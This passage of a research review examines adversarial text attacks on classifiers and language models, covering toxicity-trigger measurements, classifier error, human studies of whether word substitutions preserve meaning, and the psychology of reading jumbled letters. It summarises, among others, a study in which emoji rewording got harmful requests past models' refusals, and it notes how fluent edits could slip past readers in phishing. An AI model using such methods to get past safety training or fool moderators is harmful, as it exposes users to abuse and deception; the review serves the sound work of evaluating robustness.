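The paper that reports the 20% for Llama describes it as an average toxicity score, but it is more likely the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic output in a series of attempts, which is the usual meaning in this field. For toxic prompts, the paper reports 98.75% for the Llama base model beside an expected maximum score of 0.84, and an average cannot exceed a maximum. This may explain why the 20% seems to conflict with how rarely Goethals and colleagues saw toxic output.

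That measure rises quickly with the number of attempts. If each output has a 0.6% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is

1 − 0.994²⁵ ≈ 14%.

So a model that writes toxic text once in 170 attempts can have a "toxicity probability" of 14%. Both numbers are useful. A company that serves millions of replies should care about rare failures, but a reader who sees only the 14% could wrongly conclude that the model gives one polite user in seven a toxic reply.

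Later training can also undo some of the improvement. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied instruction-tuned models that developers had trained further to reason step by step. With neutral instructions, average toxicity rose from 17.72% to 41.93% in models that had learned from worked examples of reasoning, and to 31.37% in models trained by rewarding good answers. Telling the models not to be toxic made almost no difference to the first group, which still scored 40.89%. All the prompts were toxic, so these figures don't measure how often the models abuse people who write politely.

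### How a classifier's errors affect the count

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of outputs, so most of these studies rely on a toxicity classifier. Its mistakes matter most when toxicity is rare. Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies, of which 50 are toxic. A classifier that catches 80% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will flag 40 toxic replies and about 100 clean ones, so the reported toxicity rate will be about 1.4% instead of 0.5%.

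When toxicity is common, the same classifier instead underestimates its rate. If 6,000 of the 10,000 replies are toxic, it flags 4,800 of them and 40 clean ones, so the reported rate is 48% instead of 60%. Comparing a neutral prompt with a strong trigger would then understate the trigger's effect.

More runs reduce random variation, but they do not correct a classifier's consistent mistakes. If the classifier tends to mistake talk of pigs for insults, a prompt about a piglet will look reliably toxic however often one runs it. Masking "piglet" reduced OLMo's count from 26 to 1, which would fit either real insults or mistaken flags, and only a person reading the outputs could tell which it was. Goethals and colleagues say they assume an adequate classifier.

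A search that uses the classifier's score makes such mistakes more likely. When Jones and colleagues put a neural toxicity classifier into ARCA's objective, the search returned texts that the classifier wrongly rated as toxic. BAE had a similar problem with antonyms, because both programs select whatever scores highly, including texts that the scorer gets wrong. Scoring tokens one by one made the search less prone to these errors, but it ignored how words combine.

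Checking results with a different classifier helps show whether they depend on the first one. When Mehrabi and colleagues let the attacker choose messages using only Toxic-bert, two other classifiers also found toxic replies, and the crowd workers confirmed that many replies were offensive. The researchers' defence did less well when checked this way. One round of it, applied to GPT-2's outputs for 100,000 prompts, reduced the number of toxic outputs by 81% according to Toxic-bert, which the defence itself used, but by only 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to a third classifier. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to Toxic-bert.

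Human ratings of toxicity are also imperfect. Mehrabi and colleagues' raters had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.53 to 0.58 on whether replies were toxic, where 1 would be perfect. A small difference between two prompts could disappear with a different group of raters.

### Equivalent texts that get different replies

The strictest test of a meaning-preserving edit in text generation would use a harmless text and a rewrite that readers agree means the same thing. The edit would succeed if the model reliably gave clean replies to the first and toxic replies to the second. None of the toxicity experiments described above tested such pairs. Wallace and colleagues added gibberish, Mehrabi and colleagues sent new messages, Jones and colleagues created prompts from scratch, and Goethals and colleagues blanked out words.

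Such a test is possible, since Sharma and colleagues used the same design for false answers, rewording questions and checking that each version implied the other. For toxicity, the main difficulty is the number of runs. An experimenter would need about 280 replies to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in toxic replies from 1% to 5% at the usual level of statistical significance, and more if the rewrite was chosen as the worst of many.

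Goethals and colleagues came closest in a test on political slant. They took 100 news headlines with many words that had earlier made OLMo's articles lean right, and replaced those words with synonyms from ChatGPT, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit". The share of articles that a classifier labelled right-leaning fell from 49.8% to 31.4%. Most of the reported synonyms seem close in meaning, though "Israeli prime minister" can replace "Netanyahu" only while he holds the office.

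A similar test on the mood of stories shows why a control is necessary. Paraphrasing the sentences that seemed responsible for negative stories reduced the average negativity score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of randomly chosen sentences reduced it to 0.31. Most of the reduction may therefore have come from the chatbot that wrote the paraphrases, since chatbots tend to make text more cheerful.

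In *When 😊 Turns Hostile*, Cui, Feng and colleagues (2025) rewrote requests for dangerous or illegal help so that emoji carried part of the meaning, and people checked that the intent had stayed the same. Seven models almost always refused the plain requests but gave extremely harmful answers to between 28% and 66% of the rewritten ones. GPT-4o's rate was 0% for the original requests, 66% for the emoji versions and 14% when they turned the emoji back into words, so the rewording itself had some effect. "Toxicity" here means helping with a harmful request, as judged by another run of GPT-4o. The results show that a change of form can get a harmful request past a model's training, which is a different failure from answering a harmless message with abuse.

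## Surveys of what readers notice and understand

Researchers who design text attacks often ask a few readers to check the output. Jin and colleagues did this for TextFooler with 100 film-review sentences and 100 sentence pairs, using two judges for each task. The judges were university-educated native English speakers who had passed a trial batch.

Two judges labelled a shuffled mix of original texts and texts altered by TextFooler. They gave the altered text the same label as its original for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. They also compared each altered text with its original and rated the two as similar (1 point), ambiguous (half a point) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 and 0.86 respectively. These figures suggest that TextFooler's edits seldom changed what a reader understood. But a result of 92% on 100 texts is compatible with a true rate from about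 85% to 96%, and two people may not read the way most others do.

Most other checks were about as small. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) counts the judges in 15 papers on attacks. It lists three judges each for BAE, BERT-Attack and the particle swarm attack, 20 for the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and none for three others. The largest check, of the TextBugger attack, had 297 participants, but they judged the naturalness of single words, not sentences.

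Some of these counts may be the number of people who saw each text, not the total number of participants. For example, Dyrmishi and colleagues list ten participants for the reevaluation by Morris and colleagues, but that study collected ten answers for each text. It used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and limited how many answers frequent participants could give. Even so, small checks are still common. *Beyond Global Scalars* used three people in 2026, and Sharma and colleagues used two.

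### Similar texts and preserved meaning

Morris and colleagues argued that raters in many of these checks were asked the wrong question. A rater asked whether two sentences are similar could truthfully say yes for "The clinic is open today" and "The clinic is closed today", although they mean opposite things.

They instead put the two passages side by side, highlighted the characters that differed, and asked raters how much they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". Raters answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They counted the meaning as preserved if the average rating was at least 4 ("agree").

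TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, so neither met the standard. The raters often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten people who rated a pair chose the most common answer.

Morris and colleagues then used further ratings to set the stricter limits for TextFooler described earlier. Besides the minimum similarity of 0.98 between passages, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between the old and new words, and a grammar checker rejected any edit that added an error. The ratings and success rates changed as follows:

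| Texts | Rating before | Rating after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in success. When the researchers lifted only that limit, success on film-review sentences went back up to 52.9%. Lifting only the limit on passages brought it to 28.7%.

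Acceptable edits probably exist more often than the success rates of 5% to 14% suggest, because *BERT is Robust!* found that readers accepted some substitutions with lower similarity scores.

### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed many more people about many more attacks. They ran nine word-substitution attacks against classifiers of film and business reviews from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. The attacks produced 25,283 successful examples, from which the researchers drew just over 3,000, none longer than 50 words.

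They found 178 of the participants through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and paid another 200 through Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. Of the 378, 136 were native or bilingual speakers of English, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited working proficiency. An introduction told them that a program makes a "computer-altered" text by replacing some words with others. The questionnaire had three parts:

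- Each person first read five originals and five altered texts in random order, never two versions of the same text. They labelled each one positive or negative, said whether it respected the rules of grammar, rated how clear it was, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they chose the computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
- They then saw four more altered texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and had to pick exactly that many.
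- Finally, they saw the same four texts next to the originals and said whether the edits had added grammar errors and whether they had kept the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

| Attack | Readers gave the right label | Readers called it computer-altered | Changed words found, number known | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 1.7 |
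| PSO (particle swarm) | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 52.38% | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | – | – |

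CLARE, like BAE and BERT-Attack, takes its replacements from a masked language model. FGA and IGA are variants of the genetic attack. PWWS and Kuleshov use greedy searches, as TextFooler does.

Readers gave 28.14% of the altered texts the wrong label, but that is not the share of edits that changed the sentiment. The same readers also disagreed with the official label on 11.22% of the originals. Suppose they misjudge 11.22% of texts whether or not a program has altered them, and that a share q of the edits reversed the sentiment while the rest left it alone. Then

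q(1 − 0.1122) + (1 − q)(0.1122) = 0.2814,

which gives q ≈ 0.22. If the bad edits instead made the sentiment impossible to read, so that readers had to guess, their share would be about 0.44, because a guess matches the original label half the time. The labels alone can't tell these two cases apart.

For TextFooler, the gap between altered texts and originals is three percentage points, which could be random variation. BAE and CLARE did barely better than chance. BAE's result fits the antonym problem described earlier.

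The attacks preserved the label much better than the meaning. Readers usually labelled the texts from both attacks correctly, but their average rating for meaning was 2.47 for TextFooler, between "somehow" and "almost", and close to "somehow" for Kuleshov.

### What made readers suspicious

Readers judged 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals to be computer-altered. Morris and colleagues had asked raters a similar question about TextFooler's film-review sentences, and the raters chose "computer-altered" in 570 of 1,000 judgments of altered sentences and 186 of 1,000 judgments of originals.

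Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the rate for original texts. An edit that leaves a sentence easy to understand may therefore attract little attention.

Suspicion also rose with the number of changed words, and the survey contained an unusually large share of heavy edits. The researchers tried to spread the texts evenly across levels of editing, up to 40% of the words, so 149 of the 192 labels that readers gave to TextFooler's texts were for texts with more than a fifth of the words changed. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler changed about 17% of the words in film-review sentences and a smaller share in longer reviews, so its usual output would probably draw suspicion less often than the 61.5% found in the survey. FGA's low rate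 may be partly due to its 20% limit on changed words, although IGA had the same limit and drew suspicion 59.1% of the time. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the right label.

When readers knew how many words had changed, they found 52.38% of them. Roughly a quarter of the words had changed in the typical text of that part, so picking that many words at random would have found about a quarter of the changes on average. Readers therefore did about twice as well as chance but still missed almost half of the changes. When they did not know the number, they found 45.28% of the changes in the texts they already suspected.

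Dyrmishi and colleagues may have reversed one of their results. They report that readers were less suspicious of altered texts in which they saw grammar errors (44.6%) than of those in which they saw none (73.0%), and conclude that grammar does not explain suspicion. But they asked readers whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as a report of errors, readers were actually more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect. The same mistake would explain two other odd results. BERT-Attack's texts seemed to have the fewest errors when readers saw them alone and the most when they saw them beside the originals. Reported errors also seemed to fall as the number of changed words rose, while the errors found by an automatic grammar checker increased.

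### One substitution at a time

People who compare two long texts may overlook a changed word, so *BERT is Robust!* showed crowd workers single substitutions in short fragments, with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated 100 substitutions from each of four attacks, using a scale from 1 to 7, on whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning.

TextFooler had the highest average score, 3.47, followed by PWWS (2.70), BERT-Attack (2.55) and BAE (1.85). Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 3% of BAE's scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). PWWS had scored 3.83 when workers saw the two words without a sentence around them. Its score was probably lower in context because some synonyms fit the wrong sense of the original word.

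In a trial run with pairs of words, many of these workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The researchers then added a note that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fit the same context.

The paper's best-known figure, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning, is a calculation from these ratings. It treats a text as valid only if every substitution in it is acceptable. If a share p of substitutions is acceptable and they are independent of one another, a text with i substitutions is valid with probability

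p^i.

TextFooler's 24% for one substitution falls to 6% for two and 0.3% for four. Averaged over the number of words each attack changed, the figure is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

The estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. If some texts have many true synonyms and others have none, good substitutions will be concentrated in certain texts and the estimate will be too low. For example, if 24% of texts had only good substitutions and the rest only bad ones, 24% of texts would be valid however many words had changed. The paper argues that its estimate is more likely too high, because readers probably become less forgiving as changes add up. Ratings of whole texts could settle this, but the workers rated only words and fragments.

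### Film reviews and abusive messages

In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) checked only whether altered texts kept their label, but covered a wider range of texts and attacks. TCAB contains 1.5 million successful attacks on classifiers of sentiment and abuse, made with 12 methods that include substitutions, misspellings and look-alike characters. Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5 for how positive or toxic it was. For most texts, the label counted as preserved if the middle rating fell on the correct side of 3.

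By this measure, 67.6% of the texts kept their label. The rate was about 81% in each of the three collections of abusive messages but only 48% to 52% in the three sentiment collections. Abusive messages probably keep their label more often because many contain more than one insult, while the sentiment of a short film review may depend on a single word. In one example, changing "moron" to "moon" made the classifier mislabel the message, but the rest of the text still called its reader a fool.

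The sentiment figures are too low for the edits alone to explain. The DeepWordBug attack only misspells words, and most readers can see that "aateurish" means "amateurish". Yet only 58% of its film-review sentences and 48% of its tweets about climate change kept their labels. Some of the loss must come from careless ratings, doubtful original labels or the scoring rule. Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of unaltered texts, which would show how much. A median rating of exactly 3 counted as a failure for any positive, negative or toxic text, so workers who answered at random would have preserved these labels about 32% of the time, not 50%.

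### Success rates that readers have checked

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, used readers' ratings to correct the attack success rate. Five people with native or near-native English rated from 1 to 4 whether the original and altered texts had a similar meaning, ignoring typos and grammar. A success counted as "real" if the average rating was at least 2.5. If an attack fools a classifier on 90% of texts and a third of those altered texts meet that threshold, its real success rate is 30%.

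| Texts | TextFooler, reported | TextFooler, real | With the new filter, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 96.4% | 41.5% | 61.4% |
| Business reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 36.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 30.7% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 45.9% |

The raters rejected 92% of the successful edits to business reviews, even though being asked about "similar" meaning should have made them lenient. The reviews were the longest texts, so they probably contained the most substitutions, any one of which could change the meaning. The raters also rejected most of the altered tweets. This is consistent with TCAB's 81%, because a message can change in meaning and still be abusive.

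The last column shows the results after Herel and colleagues replaced the Universal Sentence Encoder with their own filter, which averages the outputs of seven classifiers, some of them trained to recognise sentiment or emotion. The encoder gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, and the new filter gave them 0.63. With the new filter, the attack found edits that readers accepted for 61.4% of film-review sentences. Morris and colleagues' limits allowed only 10.6%, but their standard of 4 out of 5 was much stricter than Herel and colleagues' average of 2.5 out of 4.

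### Substitutions that people wrote

Programs may produce poor substitutions because they choose words badly or because few good ones exist. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* by asking people to write the attacks. After three practice tasks, 43 crowd workers each edited four film reviews to try to fool a classifier built on RoBERTa. They could replace words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. A web page highlighted the words that the classifier relied on and showed the classifier's new prediction after every attempt.

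Under the full rules, the crowd workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of 170 reviews, and researchers with experience in language processing did worse. The crowd workers had managed 86% in a practice task without the rules on meaning and grammar.

A separate group then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the edited texts. Only 58% of the workers' successful texts kept the original sentiment, so about 28% of all their attempts both fooled the classifier and preserved the sentiment. In one of these, a reviewer could not believe that big stars had appeared in "one of the dullest movies" ever. A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind", and the classifier switched to "positive". Readers still rated the edited review clearly negative (1.4 out of 5) and almost as natural as the original (4.3, compared with 4.5).

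People can find valid substitution attacks by hand. The workers needed about 11 tries per success, while TextFooler needed 515 queries and the particle swarm attack about 141,000, although the workers' figure leaves out the queries used to produce the highlighting. Among texts that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment, raters' naturalness ratings did not differ significantly between the workers' edits and those of any program.

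The programs preserved the reviews' sentiment more often than the workers did. TextFooler fooled the classifier on 99.4% of the same reviews, and 93% of its successful edits preserved the sentiment. But these were long reviews, in which reversing one sentence may not change the overall sentiment. In the review above, TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", so that sentence now praises the film. Readers still gave the whole review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest was negative.

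### Why TextFooler's results range from 4% to 93%

Every one of these studies tested TextFooler, and their results look impossible to reconcile until one compares the questions.

| What had to stay the same | Study | Share of TextFooler's texts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a long film review | Mozes and colleagues | 93% |
| Sentiment of a film-review sentence | Jin and colleagues | 92% |
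| Sentiment of a review of up to 50 words | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 86% |
| Sentiment of a film-review sentence | Asthana and colleagues | 43% |
| Meaning of a film-review sentence | Herel and colleagues | 43% |
| Meaning of a business review | Herel and colleagues | 8% |
| Meaning of every changed fragment | *BERT is Robust!* | about 4% (calculated) |

In three of the four studies of labels, TextFooler usually left the sentiment unchanged. The fourth is the one in which even misspelled reviews often failed. The studies of meaning all give much lower figures, which fall as texts get longer or the standard gets stricter.

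A classifier that labels a garbled but plainly hostile review positive has made an error, and most of TextFooler's successes against sentiment classifiers are probably errors of this kind. But the claim that TextFooler's edits preserve meaning is wrong for most of the texts that readers have checked. Attacks such as BAE and CLARE often change the correct label of short reviews too, so their successes are weaker evidence of classifier error.

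### Survey raters and ordinary readers

Raters in these surveys knew that programs had altered some of the texts, and half the texts in Dyrmishi and colleagues' first task were altered. Someone skimming reviews or email has no such warning and would probably notice less. But a person about to send money may read more carefully than someone paid £3 to complete a questionnaire.

Readers' suspicion would also be a poor guide where altered texts are rare. If a program altered 1,000 of 100,000 messages, and readers were as suspicious as those in the survey, they would flag about 600 of the altered messages and about 21,200 of the genuine ones. Fewer than 3% of the flagged messages would be altered.

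Raters who compare two versions side by side can also see when a changed word has altered the meaning. An ordinary reader has only the altered text and, if it is clear and fluent, no sign that the original said something else. Ratings of preserved meaning therefore measure how faithful an edit is, but not whether an ordinary reader would notice an unfaithful one.

Most of the ratings also concern the sentiment of English reviews, which readers can often judge from two or three words. A phishing email must be clear and convincing as well. The survey found that altered texts were harder to understand (2.60 out of 4 for clarity, versus 3.44 for the originals) and that unclear texts made readers suspicious. An attack that preserves the sentiment of 86% of reviews could therefore spoil a much larger share of phishing emails than of reviews.

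## Reading experiments and studies of model internals

Surveys record what people believe they noticed and understood. Psychologists have also measured people's reading times, eye movements and mistakes, and the results help explain why an edit can change a model's answer without changing what a reader understands. The reader may be unable to see the edit, may overlook it, or may notice it and work out what the text should say.

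Invisible edits need no psychological explanation, because readers never see them. Readers do see misspellings and changed words, so the reason they still understand the text must lie in how people read.

### Swapped letters

Readers tolerate letters in the wrong order much better than wrong letters. To most people "gadren" looks more like "garden" than "gatsen" does, although both differ from "garden" in the same two places. Psychologists call this the transposed-letter effect and measure it mainly with two tasks.

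In a lexical decision task, people press one key if a string of letters is a word and another if it is not. Mirault and Grainger (2021), in *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, put the strings on road signs in a simulated drive along a motorway. Their 68 French-speaking participants mistook 11% to 16% of the strings with two swapped letters for real words, but only 1% to 2% of those with two replaced letters. They also took 68 to 96 milliseconds longer to correctly reject strings with swapped letters than strings with replaced letters. People who accept "gadren" as a word have missed the edit, even though their only task was to tell words from non-words.

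Masked priming tests an earlier stage of reading. A row of hash marks appears for half a second, then a string called the prime for about 50 milliseconds, and then the word people must respond to. They respond faster to JUDGE after "jugde" than after "jupte". The prime disappears too quickly for anyone to work out the misspelling, so readers tolerate it without deliberately correcting it. However, *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition* summarises experiments in which primes for DESIGN helped less as more letters were replaced, from "desihn" to "dewvgn" to "dzbtkn".

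### A code that combines shape and position

In *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex can explain jumbled word reading* (2020), Agrawal, Hari and Arun proposed that much of readers' tolerance of jumbled letters comes from vision rather than knowledge of language. They first timed people finding one letter among 15 copies of another. A W is harder to find among Ns than a T is, so W must look more like N than T does. They used these times to build ten artificial neurons, each of which responds more strongly to some letters than to others.

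A neuron's response to a string is a weighted sum of its responses to the letters. For two letters A and B,

r_AB = w₁r_A + w₂r_B,

where r_A and r_B are the responses to the single letters and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two positions. Swapping the letters therefore changes the response by

r_AB − r_BA = (w₁ − w₂)(r_A − r_B).

If the weights were equal, the neuron would give the same total for AB and BA. If they are nearly equal, a swap makes little difference. Suppose a neuron responds to A with 3 and to B with 1, and the weights are 0.55 for the first letter and 0.45 for the second. Then AB gives 2.10 and BA gives 1.90. Replacing the B in AB with a letter that gives a response of 5 raises the total to 3.90, a change nine times as large as the swap. Replacing it with a look-alike that gives 1.5 raises the total only to 2.33.

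On a screen full of FORGETs, people find OFRGET easily, but FOGRET is hard to pick out. Agrawal and colleagues' model gives extra weight to the first letter, so a swap at the start of the word changes the model's code for the word more than a swap in the middle. Replacing the G with a C (FORCET) also changes the code less than replacing it with an X (FORXET), because C looks more like G.

Agrawal and colleagues then tested the model on a lexical decision task with 16 students, 450 words and 450 non-words. A string whose code is close to that of a real word should take longer to reject, and PENICL did take longer than EPNCIL. The model's predictions correlated with the response times at 0.70, where the consistency of the data allowed a maximum of about 0.84. Part of that fit came from adjusting the weights to the same responses. When they fitted the model to half of the participants and tested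 it on the other half, the correlation was 0.56. For a standard count of the edits needed to turn one string into the other, it was 0.33. An attacker who limits the number of changed characters is therefore using a rather poor measure of what readers will find similar.

Brain scans of 17 people were consistent with the account. In the lateral occipital region, which responds to the shapes of objects, differences in activity between strings correlated weakly (0.16) with how different the strings looked. Average activity in the visual word form area rose with the time people took to decide (correlations of 0.52 for words and 0.47 for non-words). These are only correlations, since the experiment did not disturb either region to see whether reading suffered.

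A result from August 2026 counts against part of the account. Under the formula, swapping two letters changes the code in proportion to the difference between them, so readers should tolerate a swap of P and R, which look alike, better than a swap of L and S. Marcet, Ros-García and colleagues (2026), in *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?*, tested this prediction in Spanish with masked priming. The prime DERPESIÓN helped people recognise "depresión" about as much as EXPUSLIÓN helped with "expulsión". Shape did matter when a letter was replaced, with people recognising "neutral" in 601 milliseconds after NEVTRAL and 608 after NEZTRAL.

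Marcet and colleagues conclude that readers probably work out the order of letters after identifying them, when shape no longer matters. The two studies may also describe different moments in reading a word. Marcet and colleagues cite brain recordings in which the letters' position on the retina dominated for roughly the first 200 milliseconds and their position within the word became more prominent later. Look-alike letters and swapped letters both disrupt reading only a little, though perhaps for different reasons.

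### What jumbled text costs

Readers can recover jumbled words, but it takes extra effort. A message that spread online in the early 2000s cited a nonexistent Cambridge study to claim that the order of letters hardly matters as long as the first and last stay in place. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested this idea in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* by recording the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. In the altered sentences, about 40% of the words had two letters swapped.

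| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Fall in speed | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% | 12% |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% | 35% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 56% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them said they had not understood a few of the words. Replacing letters disrupted reading far more. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which look-alike letters inside words, as in "pncblem", doubled reading time, and dissimilar letters at the start, as in "fyoblem", quadrupled it. Comprehension also fell, except when the new letters were look-alikes inside the word.

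Readers can easily miss an 11% fall in their own reading speed. On a page explaining the hoax, a researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge notes that people are often unaware of such misspellings. A moderator or a spam victim might therefore read a lightly jumbled message without noticing anything wrong.

Readers differ in how much jumbled letters slow them down. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) compared 20 adults aged about 20 with 20 aged about 69. Both groups understood the sentences well, answering 94% of questions correctly, but letter swaps at the start of words delayed the older readers more. In another experiment, the age difference disappeared when the computer corrected each word as soon as the reader's eyes had moved past it. Older readers seem to recognise jumbled words much as younger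 ones do and then lose time going back to check them.

In *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024) review evidence that children grow more tolerant of swapped letters as their reading improves, and that the difference between the effects of swapped and replaced letters is smaller for adults with dyslexia. In their own experiment with 100 skilled adult readers, differences in spelling, vocabulary and memory had little influence on the transposed letter effect. All 100 were native English speakers and most were young, so the result is weak evidence about people who read messages in a second language. Readers also tolerate misplaced symbols in non-alphabetic scripts. In *Electrophysiological Correlates of Character Transposition in the Left and Right Visual Fields*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2021) found that Chinese readers could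 identify the characters of a two-character word shown in reverse order, though less accurately.

### Wrong words that readers miss

Most of the attacks in the surveys replaced whole words, and readers can overlook those changes too. Most people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", even if they know it was Noah who took the animals. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the original experiments, which Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. Participants had the relevant knowledge and had been warned that some questions might be faulty, but they still gave the expected answer to 52.3% of the faulty questions. The figure fell to 26.5% when people had to judge a statement true or false and Moses came at its start. Replacing Noah with Nixon eliminated the effect, so the wrong word has to be related to the right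 one.

Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. Every question included "can't say" as an option. The students gave the expected answer to 49% of the faulty questions and chose "can't say" for 39%. They chose "can't say" for only 11% of the sound questions, so they had understood the task. They may have missed some of the faults because they didn't know the facts, since a separate group of students could supply the correct name or term only about 70% of the time. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers weakened the illusion only slightly.

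One explanation is that readers check only whether a sentence roughly matches what they know. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* describes this as settling for a "good enough" representation and gives another example, "More people have been to Russia than I have", which many people accept until someone asks them what it means.

These illusions make it harder to tell whether an edit preserves meaning. Someone who answers "two" has understood the question as if it still said "Noah", even though the edit changed what the text says. Attack programs tend to pick the sort of substitute that readers miss, because they draw their candidates from the original word's nearest neighbours.

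The Moses illusion is a limited guide to how people read adversarial text. People overlook the wrong name, Moses for Noah, because they already know the story. Someone reading a new review has no memory of the original, so if a program changes "dull" to "quiet", the reader will probably believe "quiet". Attacks such as TextFooler also start with the words that matter most to the classifier. These words often carry the main point of the sentence, where readers miss fewer errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach also cite evidence that people are less prone to the illusion when text is harder to process, so clumsy edits may make readers more likely to notice the changes.

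Readers are more likely to notice when whole words are swapped. Mirault, Leflaëc and Grainger (2021), in *Orthographic relatedness and transposed-word effects in the grammatical decision task*, asked people to judge quickly whether French word sequences were grammatical. Sequences like "our are cats very tired", which become grammatical if two neighbouring words are swapped, took about 23 milliseconds (about 1%) longer to reject than matched sequences that no swap could repair. In a related experiment, people wrongly accepted 7% of the sequences with swapped words, or 11% if the two words looked alike.

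### Inferring what the writer meant

When readers do notice that something is wrong, they can ask what the writer is likely to have meant. Noisy-channel accounts treat this as a calculation of probabilities. Write x for the text on the page and s for a sentence the writer may have intended. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | x) is proportional to P(s) × P(x | s).

The first factor is how likely someone was to intend s, and the second is how likely s was to appear on the page as x. Marcet and colleagues describe Norris and Kinoshita's version of this account for single words, in which the reader is uncertain about the presence, identity and order of the letters.

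The same reasoning applies to sentences. Read literally, "The nurse gave the medicine the child" means that the medicine receives a child. Suppose people mean this once in a million sentences and mean "The nurse gave the medicine to the child" once in a thousand, and that writers leave out "to" once in 200 times. The literal reading scores 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001 and the repaired one 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.000005, so the repair is five times as likely.

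Suppose a program changes "The clinic is open today" to "The clinic is closed today". People often want to say either sentence, and hardly anyone writes "closed" for "open" by accident, so the calculation favours reading the sentence as written. If readers work like this, they will correct edits that make the text implausible but believe the rest. An attacker who makes word substitutions fluent therefore also removes the clue readers need to recover the original.

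The evidence for the account is mixed at the level of letters. If readers worked out the identity and order of letters together, look-alike letters should make a swap easier to tolerate, but Marcet and colleagues found no sign of that. Their result concerns the first fraction of a second of reading a word, so it does not show whether people weigh probabilities when a whole sentence fails to make sense.

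### From letters to tokens

Human readers' tolerance for altered text begins with letter shapes. Most language models receive tokens instead, and a small change in spelling can change every token in a word.

BERT's tokenizer splits an unfamiliar word from left to right, repeatedly taking the longest piece in its vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary contains "problem", "probe", "lem", "pr", "cb" and "lm". The correct spelling becomes a single token, whose embedding reflects the thousands of contexts in which the word appeared in training. Changing one letter to make "prcblem" gives "pr", "cb" and "lem". These pieces are rare, or turn up in unrelated words, so their embeddings carry little information about problems. Swapping two letters to make "probelm" gives "probe" and "lm", so the model starts with the embedding of a different word. "Probelm" has all seven letters of "problem", five of them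 in the right place, but shares no token with it.

The later layers of the network can still combine the pieces and use the surrounding words, much as a reader would, depending on what the model has learned. Splitting is also not the only cause of problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues' character-based network had no such tokens and still gave "loral" a representation close to that of "moral". Splitting also cannot explain the many attacks that replace one ordinary word with another.

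### Models that read scrambled text

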